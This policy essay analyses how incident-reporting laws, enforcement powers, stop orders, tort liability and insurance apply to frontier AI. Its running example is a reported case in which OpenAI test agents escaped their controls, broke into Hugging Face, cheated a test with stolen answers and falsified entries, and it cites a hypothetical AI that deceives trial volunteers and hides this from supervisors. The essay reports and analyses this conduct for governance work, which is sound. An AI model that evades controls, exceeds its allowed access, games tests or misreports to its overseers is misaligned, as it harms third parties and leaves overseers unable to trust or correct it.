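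Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million. Under Becker's rule, a 10% chance of paying that much would deter gains below $60 million. That threshold is 600 times the one for California's maximum fine.

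### Reporting the Hugging Face incident

Mission Local reports that California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they use the same definition, so officials there could easily reach the same conclusion about the next incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the answer was doubtful from the start. The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

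1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

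Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the fourth heading, which has three parts, could have required OpenAI to report.

**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that the agents might have been using every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide anything. In August, METR's investigation found that some agents had falsified entries, which makes deception easier to argue.

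The behavior arguably met the condition of occurring outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, but had not designed the test to make them attack a real company.

**Materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part, because a break-in that injured nobody is far from mass casualties. The opposite view is also defensible, because the state laws list an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and the agents carried one out against a company that distributes models to a great many others.

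The test is also circular. One purpose of a report is to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the danger has grown, until someone has investigated.

The deadlines matter as much as the definition. OpenAI discovered on July 5 that its internal service had been compromised. If the laws covered any loss of control, whether or not it caused an injury, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have been July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

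PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a US House bill that falls in between. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. A seven-day deadline counted from July 5 would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to leaders in Congress.

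Even a report on July 8 would have helped only if an official had read it at once and had the power to stop the tests. The report might also have contained very little information, since California asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list other details a regulator would want, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. An honest answer to the last question would have revealed the warnings of May and June.

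Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure, even if no one is hurt. To limit the work, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency, and could save less urgent matters for a periodic report. Regulators would be able to investigate and to revise the list of reportable events. Arnold and Llerena also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

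Reports also need to reach somebody who can use them. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government but has no similar provision for these summaries. New York's law allows its regulator to share both.

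OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It is less clear that the AI Act required this, since its definition of a serious incident also depends largely on harm. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. It gives companies five days to make a first report.

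OpenAI now also wants stricter rules in California. It has asked the state to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development so that models cannot get around internal controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has the strongest powers and may soon use them. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

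Both companies could argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test took place in the real world if the system broke into other companies' servers, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials, so it may not cover an accidental escape. If the companies win this argument, Europe's largest AI fines will not apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does. Legislators could fix this by ending the exemption whenever a system under test affects a third party.

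Most American attorneys general have no frontier AI law to enforce and must rely on their general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as described earlier, and fifteen states have sent the company their own demands. Subpoenas and demands can uncover the messages and alerts that would show who knew what, but they do not by themselves establish a breach.

Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In most states, a court order is the closest thing to a power to stop a model. Judges normally expect evidence of a likely violation and of harm that money could not repair, and the Hugging Face incident offers some evidence of both. The phrase "independent safeguards" is a weaker part of the request because it doesn't make clear what the company must do, as an order has to. A workable order might specify an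 outside evaluator, the tests it must run and the results that would allow work to resume.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in an argument described by Lawfare, says that export controls already give the federal government a de facto kill switch for frontier models, but with serious due-process problems. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a developer that receives a mistaken order has few ways to challenge it. A new statutory power to stop models, with a clear standard and a right of appeal, could protect even the developers who oppose it better than current law does.

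### What Washington would have to show

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on developers' cooperation. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency will use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. A developer that declines faces no penalty, though it might find government contracts harder to win. The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence.

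Several proposals in Congress would go further, and they differ most in what officials would have to prove and to whom.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to design their most advanced products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. They were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*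 (2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would make blocking a model much harder. The government could block a model only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not compromise their independence. The Next Web reported that the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophic risk was *imminent*.

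It matters a great deal whether officials can act before a court rules. Suppose a court takes four months to decide a case. Under the Senate draft, officials could act first, so the model would stay off the market during that time unless the court suspended their decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the public would be exposed to the model for those four months unless the court granted an emergency order. The Senate draft would prevent the harm if officials are right, but the developer would lose four months on the market if they are wrong.

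"Imminent" is also a poor standard for unlikely disasters. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people within two years. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. By the time an attack was imminent, people might have copied the model onto thousands of computers. A better standard would be that the risk is large, given the probability and size of the harm, and that the developer has not done enough to reduce it.

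The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would avoid such arguments about individual models. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials would apparently only need to show that a system had the forbidden traits.

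Such a ban is easier to apply than a duty of care if the traits are easy to measure. It would also prohibit any system with those traits, however well its developer had protected it. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The criticism is partly fair because the bill would cover far more than reckless developers. The bill's supporters can reply that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, even a careful developer would impose an unjustified risk by building one.

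The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's would override some. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called its wording on this point "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law among those the bill would displace. The post also identifies a drafting flaw that one added sentence could fix. The bill does not make its override of state rules depend on the federal duties staying in force, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws could remain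 blocked with nothing in their place.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, makes a reasonable case that a federal framework must override state law because a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. But the three state laws are a poor example of a patchwork, since they share nearly all their definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. All three would also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting once state officials had approved it, although Illinois would require that standard to include outside audits.

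Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but the administration prefers light regulation and could veto them. Until a federal bill becomes law, overriding the state laws would leave the country with fewer enforceable duties than it has today.

### Acting before anyone gets hurt

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they do little to deter a developer that could cause far more damage than it can pay for, or one that sincerely believes its model is safe. The power to order a developer to stop work addresses both cases, because it doesn't depend on the developer fearing a penalty or believing its model is dangerous.

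That power can take two forms. With licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts, so it bears the cost of delay and usually has to show that its model is safe. With stop orders, a developer may proceed until an official intervenes, which is cheaper for everyone but works only if the official learns of the danger in time. Licensing suits a few very dangerous activities that officials can define in advance, such as testing a highly capable model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, while stop orders suit dangers that nobody foresaw.

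The main practical objection is that regulators will stop many safe models. Suppose an agency reviews 100 releases a year, two of them dangerous. Its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would hold back about twelve models a year, about ten of them safe.

Even with this many mistaken stops, the policy could be worthwhile, depending on what they cost and how much harm the correct stops prevent. If each mistaken stop lasted a month and cost $100 million, the mistakes would cost $980 million a year. If each dangerous model had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and the developer used the month to fix it, the correct stops would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm a year. The policy would break even if the chance of that damage were about 0.5%. If a week were long enough to check a model, the mistakes would cost about a quarter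 as much, and the policy would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

Medicine offers evidence for both sides of the argument about lost benefits. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. But when the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that such drugs could save at least 7,000 lives a year. Similar drugs had been in use in Europe for years, and critics asked how many Americans had died while waiting for approval.

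The public is more likely to notice people harmed by a drug that regulators should have blocked than people whom a delayed drug would have saved. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious, and an AI regulator would face the same pressure. Legislators could limit this pressure by requiring the agency to lift any order to stop that it had not justified by a deadline. They should also restrict such orders to a few extreme dangers, since a model that gives mediocre legal advice, for example, does not need a federal review.

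Officials may also know too little to judge these systems. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that regulating how people use AI within a country is broadly feasible, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development at the global frontier. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says a licensing system is unnecessary because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary testing agreements with most frontier companies.

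Those agreements give officials useful experience, but a reckless developer can decline to sign one or ignore the results. Officials also lack expertise partly because they lack money. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and a federal agency could use similar fees to hire engineers. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board, and a permanent specialist body would be better suited to make these decisions than an office that also promotes the industry. Legislators could also reduce the knowledge gap by requiring the developer to prove that a model is safe. Officials would then need to find flaws in the developer's argument instead of making their own, though that still takes skill.

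Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone. Hospitals should have backups and secure networks whatever AI developers do. But Hugging Face was not using the model that broke into it, so rules for users could not have given officials any say over the test. Such rules also leave the people at risk to pay for their own protection, when the developer can often remove the danger at its source for less.

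A statute could reduce most of these problems by requiring stronger evidence for longer stops. For example, it might let an agency suspend a test or release for up to seven days if the agency had reasonable grounds to suspect a catastrophic risk or an escape. To extend the suspension, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the risk, given its likelihood and size, was greater than the harm from waiting. The developer could end the suspension sooner by showing that it had fixed the problem.

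Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the July 5 compromise within hours, and the agency could have kept the hacking tests off until about July 13 while engineers checked the repairs. The company would have had its test results about a week later.

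## Liability to victims and insurance

The hospital patient who received the wrong drug after the laboratory's system wiped the records has to bring a tort claim to recover medical costs and lost wages. Fines go to the government, and stop orders protect people only before they get hurt. The prospect of paying tort claims also gives developers a reason to take care.

The Trump administration relies heavily on the prospect of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful its developer has to be.

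### Proving negligence

In an American negligence claim, the patient must show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of injury that the law compensates.

The easy part of a victim's claim is showing that the developer owed a duty of care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably endangers, whether or not they have a contract with it. In one of their hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the laboratory's, a model under test writes a computer worm that gets through a weakness in the containment and damages millions of machines. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.

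However, the duty mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. If the hospital closes for a week and the pharmacy next door loses its customers, the pharmacy usually can't recover anything, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Ramakrishnan's example, a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, and nobody would have to pay under existing negligence law.

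Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. Breaking into a hospital's computers would qualify, though a court would have to read "releasing" broadly to cover a system that escaped from a test. Hacking law does not fill the gap because, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the main US statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show for an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

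**Secrecy** makes it expensive to prove that the laboratory was careless. The engineer's message to the manager is on the laboratory's servers. A court can order the laboratory to hand it over, but usually only if the patient's complaint survives an early motion to dismiss. The patient needs no evidence at that stage, but generally has to allege facts that make carelessness plausible. If the claim is worth $400,000 and has a 60% chance of success, its expected value is $240,000. If proving carelessness costs $300,000 in legal and expert fees, the patient is better off not suing.

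Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let a jury infer carelessness from the system's behaviour alone, which might cut that cost to $50,000 and make the claim worth bringing. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of egregious behaviour could eventually find evidence of negligence without these rules. But the cost of looking for it lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some of them from suing.

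**Causation** is harder to fix. The hospital may never learn which AI system broke in, or even that one was involved. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models got into in 2026 didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Victims must also show that better precautions would probably have prevented the harm, which courts usually take to mean a chance above 50%.

Suppose criminals use a model with carelessly built filters to break into 100 hospitals, and proper filters would have stopped 40 of the break-ins. Each hospital can show only a 40% chance that the bad filters caused its loss, so all 100 lose in court and the developer pays nothing for the 40 break-ins it caused. If proper filters would have stopped 60, all 100 hospitals win and the developer also pays for the 40 break-ins it didn't cause.

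Letting every hospital recover 40% of its loss would be more accurate. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about women injured by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from the manufacturers according to each company's share of the market.

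**Misuse by others** may give developers another defence, because courts may excuse a defendant if somebody else's wrongdoing was unforeseeable. AI developers will find this hard to argue when their own safety frameworks list the same misuse as a danger. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes shield companies from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and that states have differed widely from one another in how they treat gun manufacturers after mass shootings. They expect similar disagreement about AI.

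### Claims that do not require carelessness

To win a *product liability* claim, the patient must show that the system counts as a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect caused the injury. For a design defect, many states also require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which raises much of the same argument about care as a negligence claim.

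American courts have usually treated software as a service unless it is part of a physical product, but that may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. The claim was about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

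The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model state law that would classify frontier models as products. The institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says courts would judge defects by human control, security and testing before release. The law would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto smaller companies that use its models.

None of this helps the patient, because the laboratory never sold or released the system that wiped the records. Ramakrishnan objects more generally that product liability does not cover harm from internal deployment, stolen models or many free releases.

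The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect causes death, injury or damage to private property, the maker must pay even if it was careful. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either or both, provided the victim shows that what it presumes is likely. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

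These presumptions deal with secrecy much better than American negligence law does. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a hospital or Hugging Face. It also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which the laboratory could probably prove.

American law also imposes strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as storing explosives in a town. The patient would have to prove only that the activity qualifies and that its characteristic danger caused the injury, not that there was carelessness or a defect. Judges consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. They rarely add new activities to the category. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990),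 a federal appeals court refused to add shipping a toxic chemical by rail through Chicago, because careful handling would have prevented the leak.

An AI developer could use the same reasoning, but at some risk. If the laboratory argues that care would have contained the system, the patient can ask why the laboratory left the connection open.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Main obstacle |
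|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The laboratory was careless and this caused the injury | The evidence is inside the laboratory |
| Product liability, United States | A defective product caused the injury | The laboratory never sold the system |
| Product liability, European Union | The same, with presumptions in the patient's favour | The laboratory never put the system on the market |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity qualifies and its characteristic danger caused the injury | Courts rarely accept new activities |

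### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face, the best-known victim so far, does not appear to have sued OpenAI or explained why not. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for the $100 million worth of computing mentioned earlier.

Hugging Face was probably sensible to negotiate rather than sue. OpenAI had admitted the break-in, so Hugging Face did not face the usual difficulty of tracing an attack. But most of its known losses were clean-up costs, which a court might call purely financial. Even if it had won completely, it would have recovered only the losses it could prove, perhaps a few million dollars and perhaps years later. By negotiating, it could ask for far more, in a form that OpenAI has in large quantities. The companies also do business with each other, and lawsuits tend to damage such relationships.

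Such a private deal does less for other potential victims because it sets no precedent and requires nobody to testify under oath about the June 27 alert. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, which is one reason the law develops slowly. A developer that mostly injures its own business partners may hardly ever face a judgment.

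### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Even if every victim sued and won, a developer could not pay damages that exceed everything it owns. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the money earlier, in cases where the developer can still pay. If a system caused modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer's conduct risked.

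Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

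An award of $2 billion is too low unless the smaller harm was certain to happen. Suppose that, when the developer deployed the system, there was a 10% chance that a failure like this one would occur and lead to a judgment. The developer could then expect to pay only 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk with an expected loss of $2 billion. To make the developer pay for the whole risk on average, the court must divide the expected loss by that 10% chance, which gives an award of $20 billion. Regulators must raise fines in the same way to allow for offenders who escape punishment.

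A jury might reach $20 billion without dividing. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the system was deceptive, and that a deceptive system was certain to harm the trial and had a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe. Before deployment, the overall risk of catastrophe was 0.2%. After the trial, everyone knows the system was deceptive, so the jury may estimate the risk at 2%, and 2% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. A jury that used the 2% and also divided by 10% would count the same fact twice and award $200 billion. A statute would have to specify which estimate to use.

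*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, discusses a formula that also accounts for the total compensatory damages a developer could have expected to pay. One way to use that figure is to divide the expected loss from the catastrophe by it, then multiply each victim's damages by the result. In the clinical trial, expected compensation was 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. The ratio is therefore 2,000, and multiplying the $10 million of harm by it gives the same $20 billion.

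The awards get very large when the smaller harm is unlikely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion.

| Chance of a smaller case reaching judgment | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

Almost nobody could pay $100 billion, about what Alphabet earned in 2024. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything, but a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of only $100 million, a tenth of the risk it imposed. Insurance would not cover the difference. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. California and New York also do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted insurers to price these risks would have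 to change that rule.

The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The clinical trial award would be 2,000 times the compensatory damages. Courts can consider potential harm, and in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss partly on that ground. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff, and Weil's awards are mostly for potential harm to other people.

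Weil acknowledges that courts dislike punitive damages that are a high multiple of compensatory damages, and that they normally require malice or recklessness before awarding any. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot waive a constitutional limit on the multiple. Collecting the money as a civil penalty payable to the state might be safer. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the money would go to the public that was endangered, and no plaintiff would receive $200 million for a $100,000 injury.

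Developers might also respond by preventing the small failures and leaving the large risk alone. A filter that stopped AI systems from lying to trial volunteers would end that kind of lawsuit without making a deceptive system any safer. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and, in setting punitive damages, would give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the uninsurable one. If a precaution reduces only the smaller harm, the punitive award should be close to zero. This will be hard to estimate, but any regulator that sets safety rules for catastrophes has to make similar guesses.

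The proposal works best for dangers that often cause smaller incidents first, with awards that developers can afford to pay. Escapes during hacking tests seem to be one such danger. If the Hugging Face break-in had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and the tests had a 10% chance of producing a break-in like it, the award would be $1 billion ($100 million in expected damage divided by 10%). A large developer could pay that, and the amount would be large enough to matter to it. If a danger causes no smaller incidents first, courts would have no case in which to charge a developer for the risk.

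### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill takes a simpler approach, making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- 100 or more deaths
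- serious injury to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion or more in property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are powerful enough to cause such harm. Only the companies that train or control the models would be liable. Businesses that use them, ordinary software developers, universities and end users would be exempt. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and companies could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

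The strictest rule covers *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version of it causes within five years of release. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to be confident that the model is safe before releasing it. The rule would probably end the free release of the most capable models, unless somebody agreed to insure them.

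The 12-month rule is a good idea because a model that contributed to nine deaths a month would otherwise never reach the threshold. But the cutoff is still abrupt. If 99 people died instead of 100, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect, not only causation. Neither of the institute's bills would give the patient in the laboratory example anything new, since one death is too few to count as a catastrophe and a system in testing is probably not a product on sale.

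The bill also imposes its strongest liability for the harms developers are least able to pay for, and the institute's summary lists no duty to carry insurance or hold reserves.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability can discourage developers from offering useful products. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would be worth $5 billion to people who defend computer systems, would earn its developer $200 million, and would enable criminals to do an expected $500 million of damage despite reasonable safeguards. The total benefits are about ten times the harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $300 million by offering the model, so it would keep the model to itself. Under negligence law, it could offer the model as long as it took reasonable care.

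Weil responds that the government should subsidise the benefits directly and make developers pay for all the harm. That works in theory, but in practice officials would have to recognise each benefit in advance and find the money for it. Weil's stronger argument is that negligence law only pushes developers to adopt precautions that already exist. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so a rule that rewards companies for *inventing* precautions has an advantage.

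Whether strict liability or negligence works better depends on the activity. When a developer releases a model, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, so Ramakrishnan's objection is strong. When a developer tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, outsiders gain much less from any single run and have no chance to protect themselves. Strict liability for escapes from such tests, with no minimum death toll, would help the patient without discouraging many useful products. Negligence could govern other activities, with Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule reducing the burden of proof.

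Under either kind of liability, a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence against itself, a side effect that Ramakrishnan finds especially disturbing. The problem is probably worse under negligence, where knowing about a risk helps to prove fault. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability law can fully solve this, and that governments or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are looking for dangers. Legislators could at least keep safety reports made to a regulator out of damages claims, as US law does with air accident reports, while leaving the underlying logs available to victims.

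### Bills in Congress

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

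The two proposals would treat the Hugging Face break-in differently. Under Trahan's draft, OpenAI's argument that its agents had used an unknown flaw in another company's software would not matter, because that argument is about whether OpenAI took enough care. Under the Senate bill, a court would still have to decide which limits were reasonable for a test meant to measure hacking with the safeguards off, and OpenAI might have a decent defense.

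Trahan's draft is closer to what the patient needs, provided the final text covers internal tests as well as products that customers use. Its chances have improved since October. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them. But Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators liable for what they build, so the administration would find a liability bill harder to oppose than a licensing bill.

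### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. Insurers have acted as safety inspectors before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the annual premium would be at least that much. If better isolation halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by $5 million a year, and a $2 million upgrade would pay for itself within months. The developer would then have a financial reason to improve before any accident, even if it sincerely believed its system was safe. Premiums could therefore influence optimistic developers whom fines do not deter.

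Weil would make insurance compulsory and increase the required cover as models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy its model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to set aside enough money instead, so the insurer would in effect be issuing licences. The requirement should start before testing, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

However, an insurer considers only the losses it has to pay. If the policy in the example were capped at $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and it would have little reason to demand the $2 million upgrade. It would also be indifferent between a $1 billion accident and the end of civilisation. Compulsory insurance is therefore a good way to regulate accidents of ordinary size, but the largest ones also require a public regulator.

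American nuclear power has used such a combination since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

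The shared payment gives each operator a reason to worry about careless rivals. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. Its ratings can affect a plant's insurance premiums. AI developers have no comparable arrangement, and a competitor clause gives them a reason to copy a careless rival rather than report it. If six developers each had to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any one of them, the fund would total up to $60 billion, and each would have good reason to report a rival that tested without monitoring.

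Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the liability rules only need to ensure that victims get paid. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and a cap on liability would relieve developers of responsibility for the worst outcomes. This criticism applies to the cap more than to the shared fund. A legislature could keep the fund but require the developer that caused the disaster to pay first, up to everything it owns. Without that requirement, the developer would bear only a sixth of a $60 billion loss.

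Insurers are wary of covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* attributes part of the difficulty to the unpredictable ways models fail, which make it hard to establish what was foreseeable and what caused a loss.

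Accidents that happen together are an even bigger problem for insurers. If 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 150. If they all use the same model and one flaw affects them all, there may be no claims for 99 years and then $10 billion in claims in a day.

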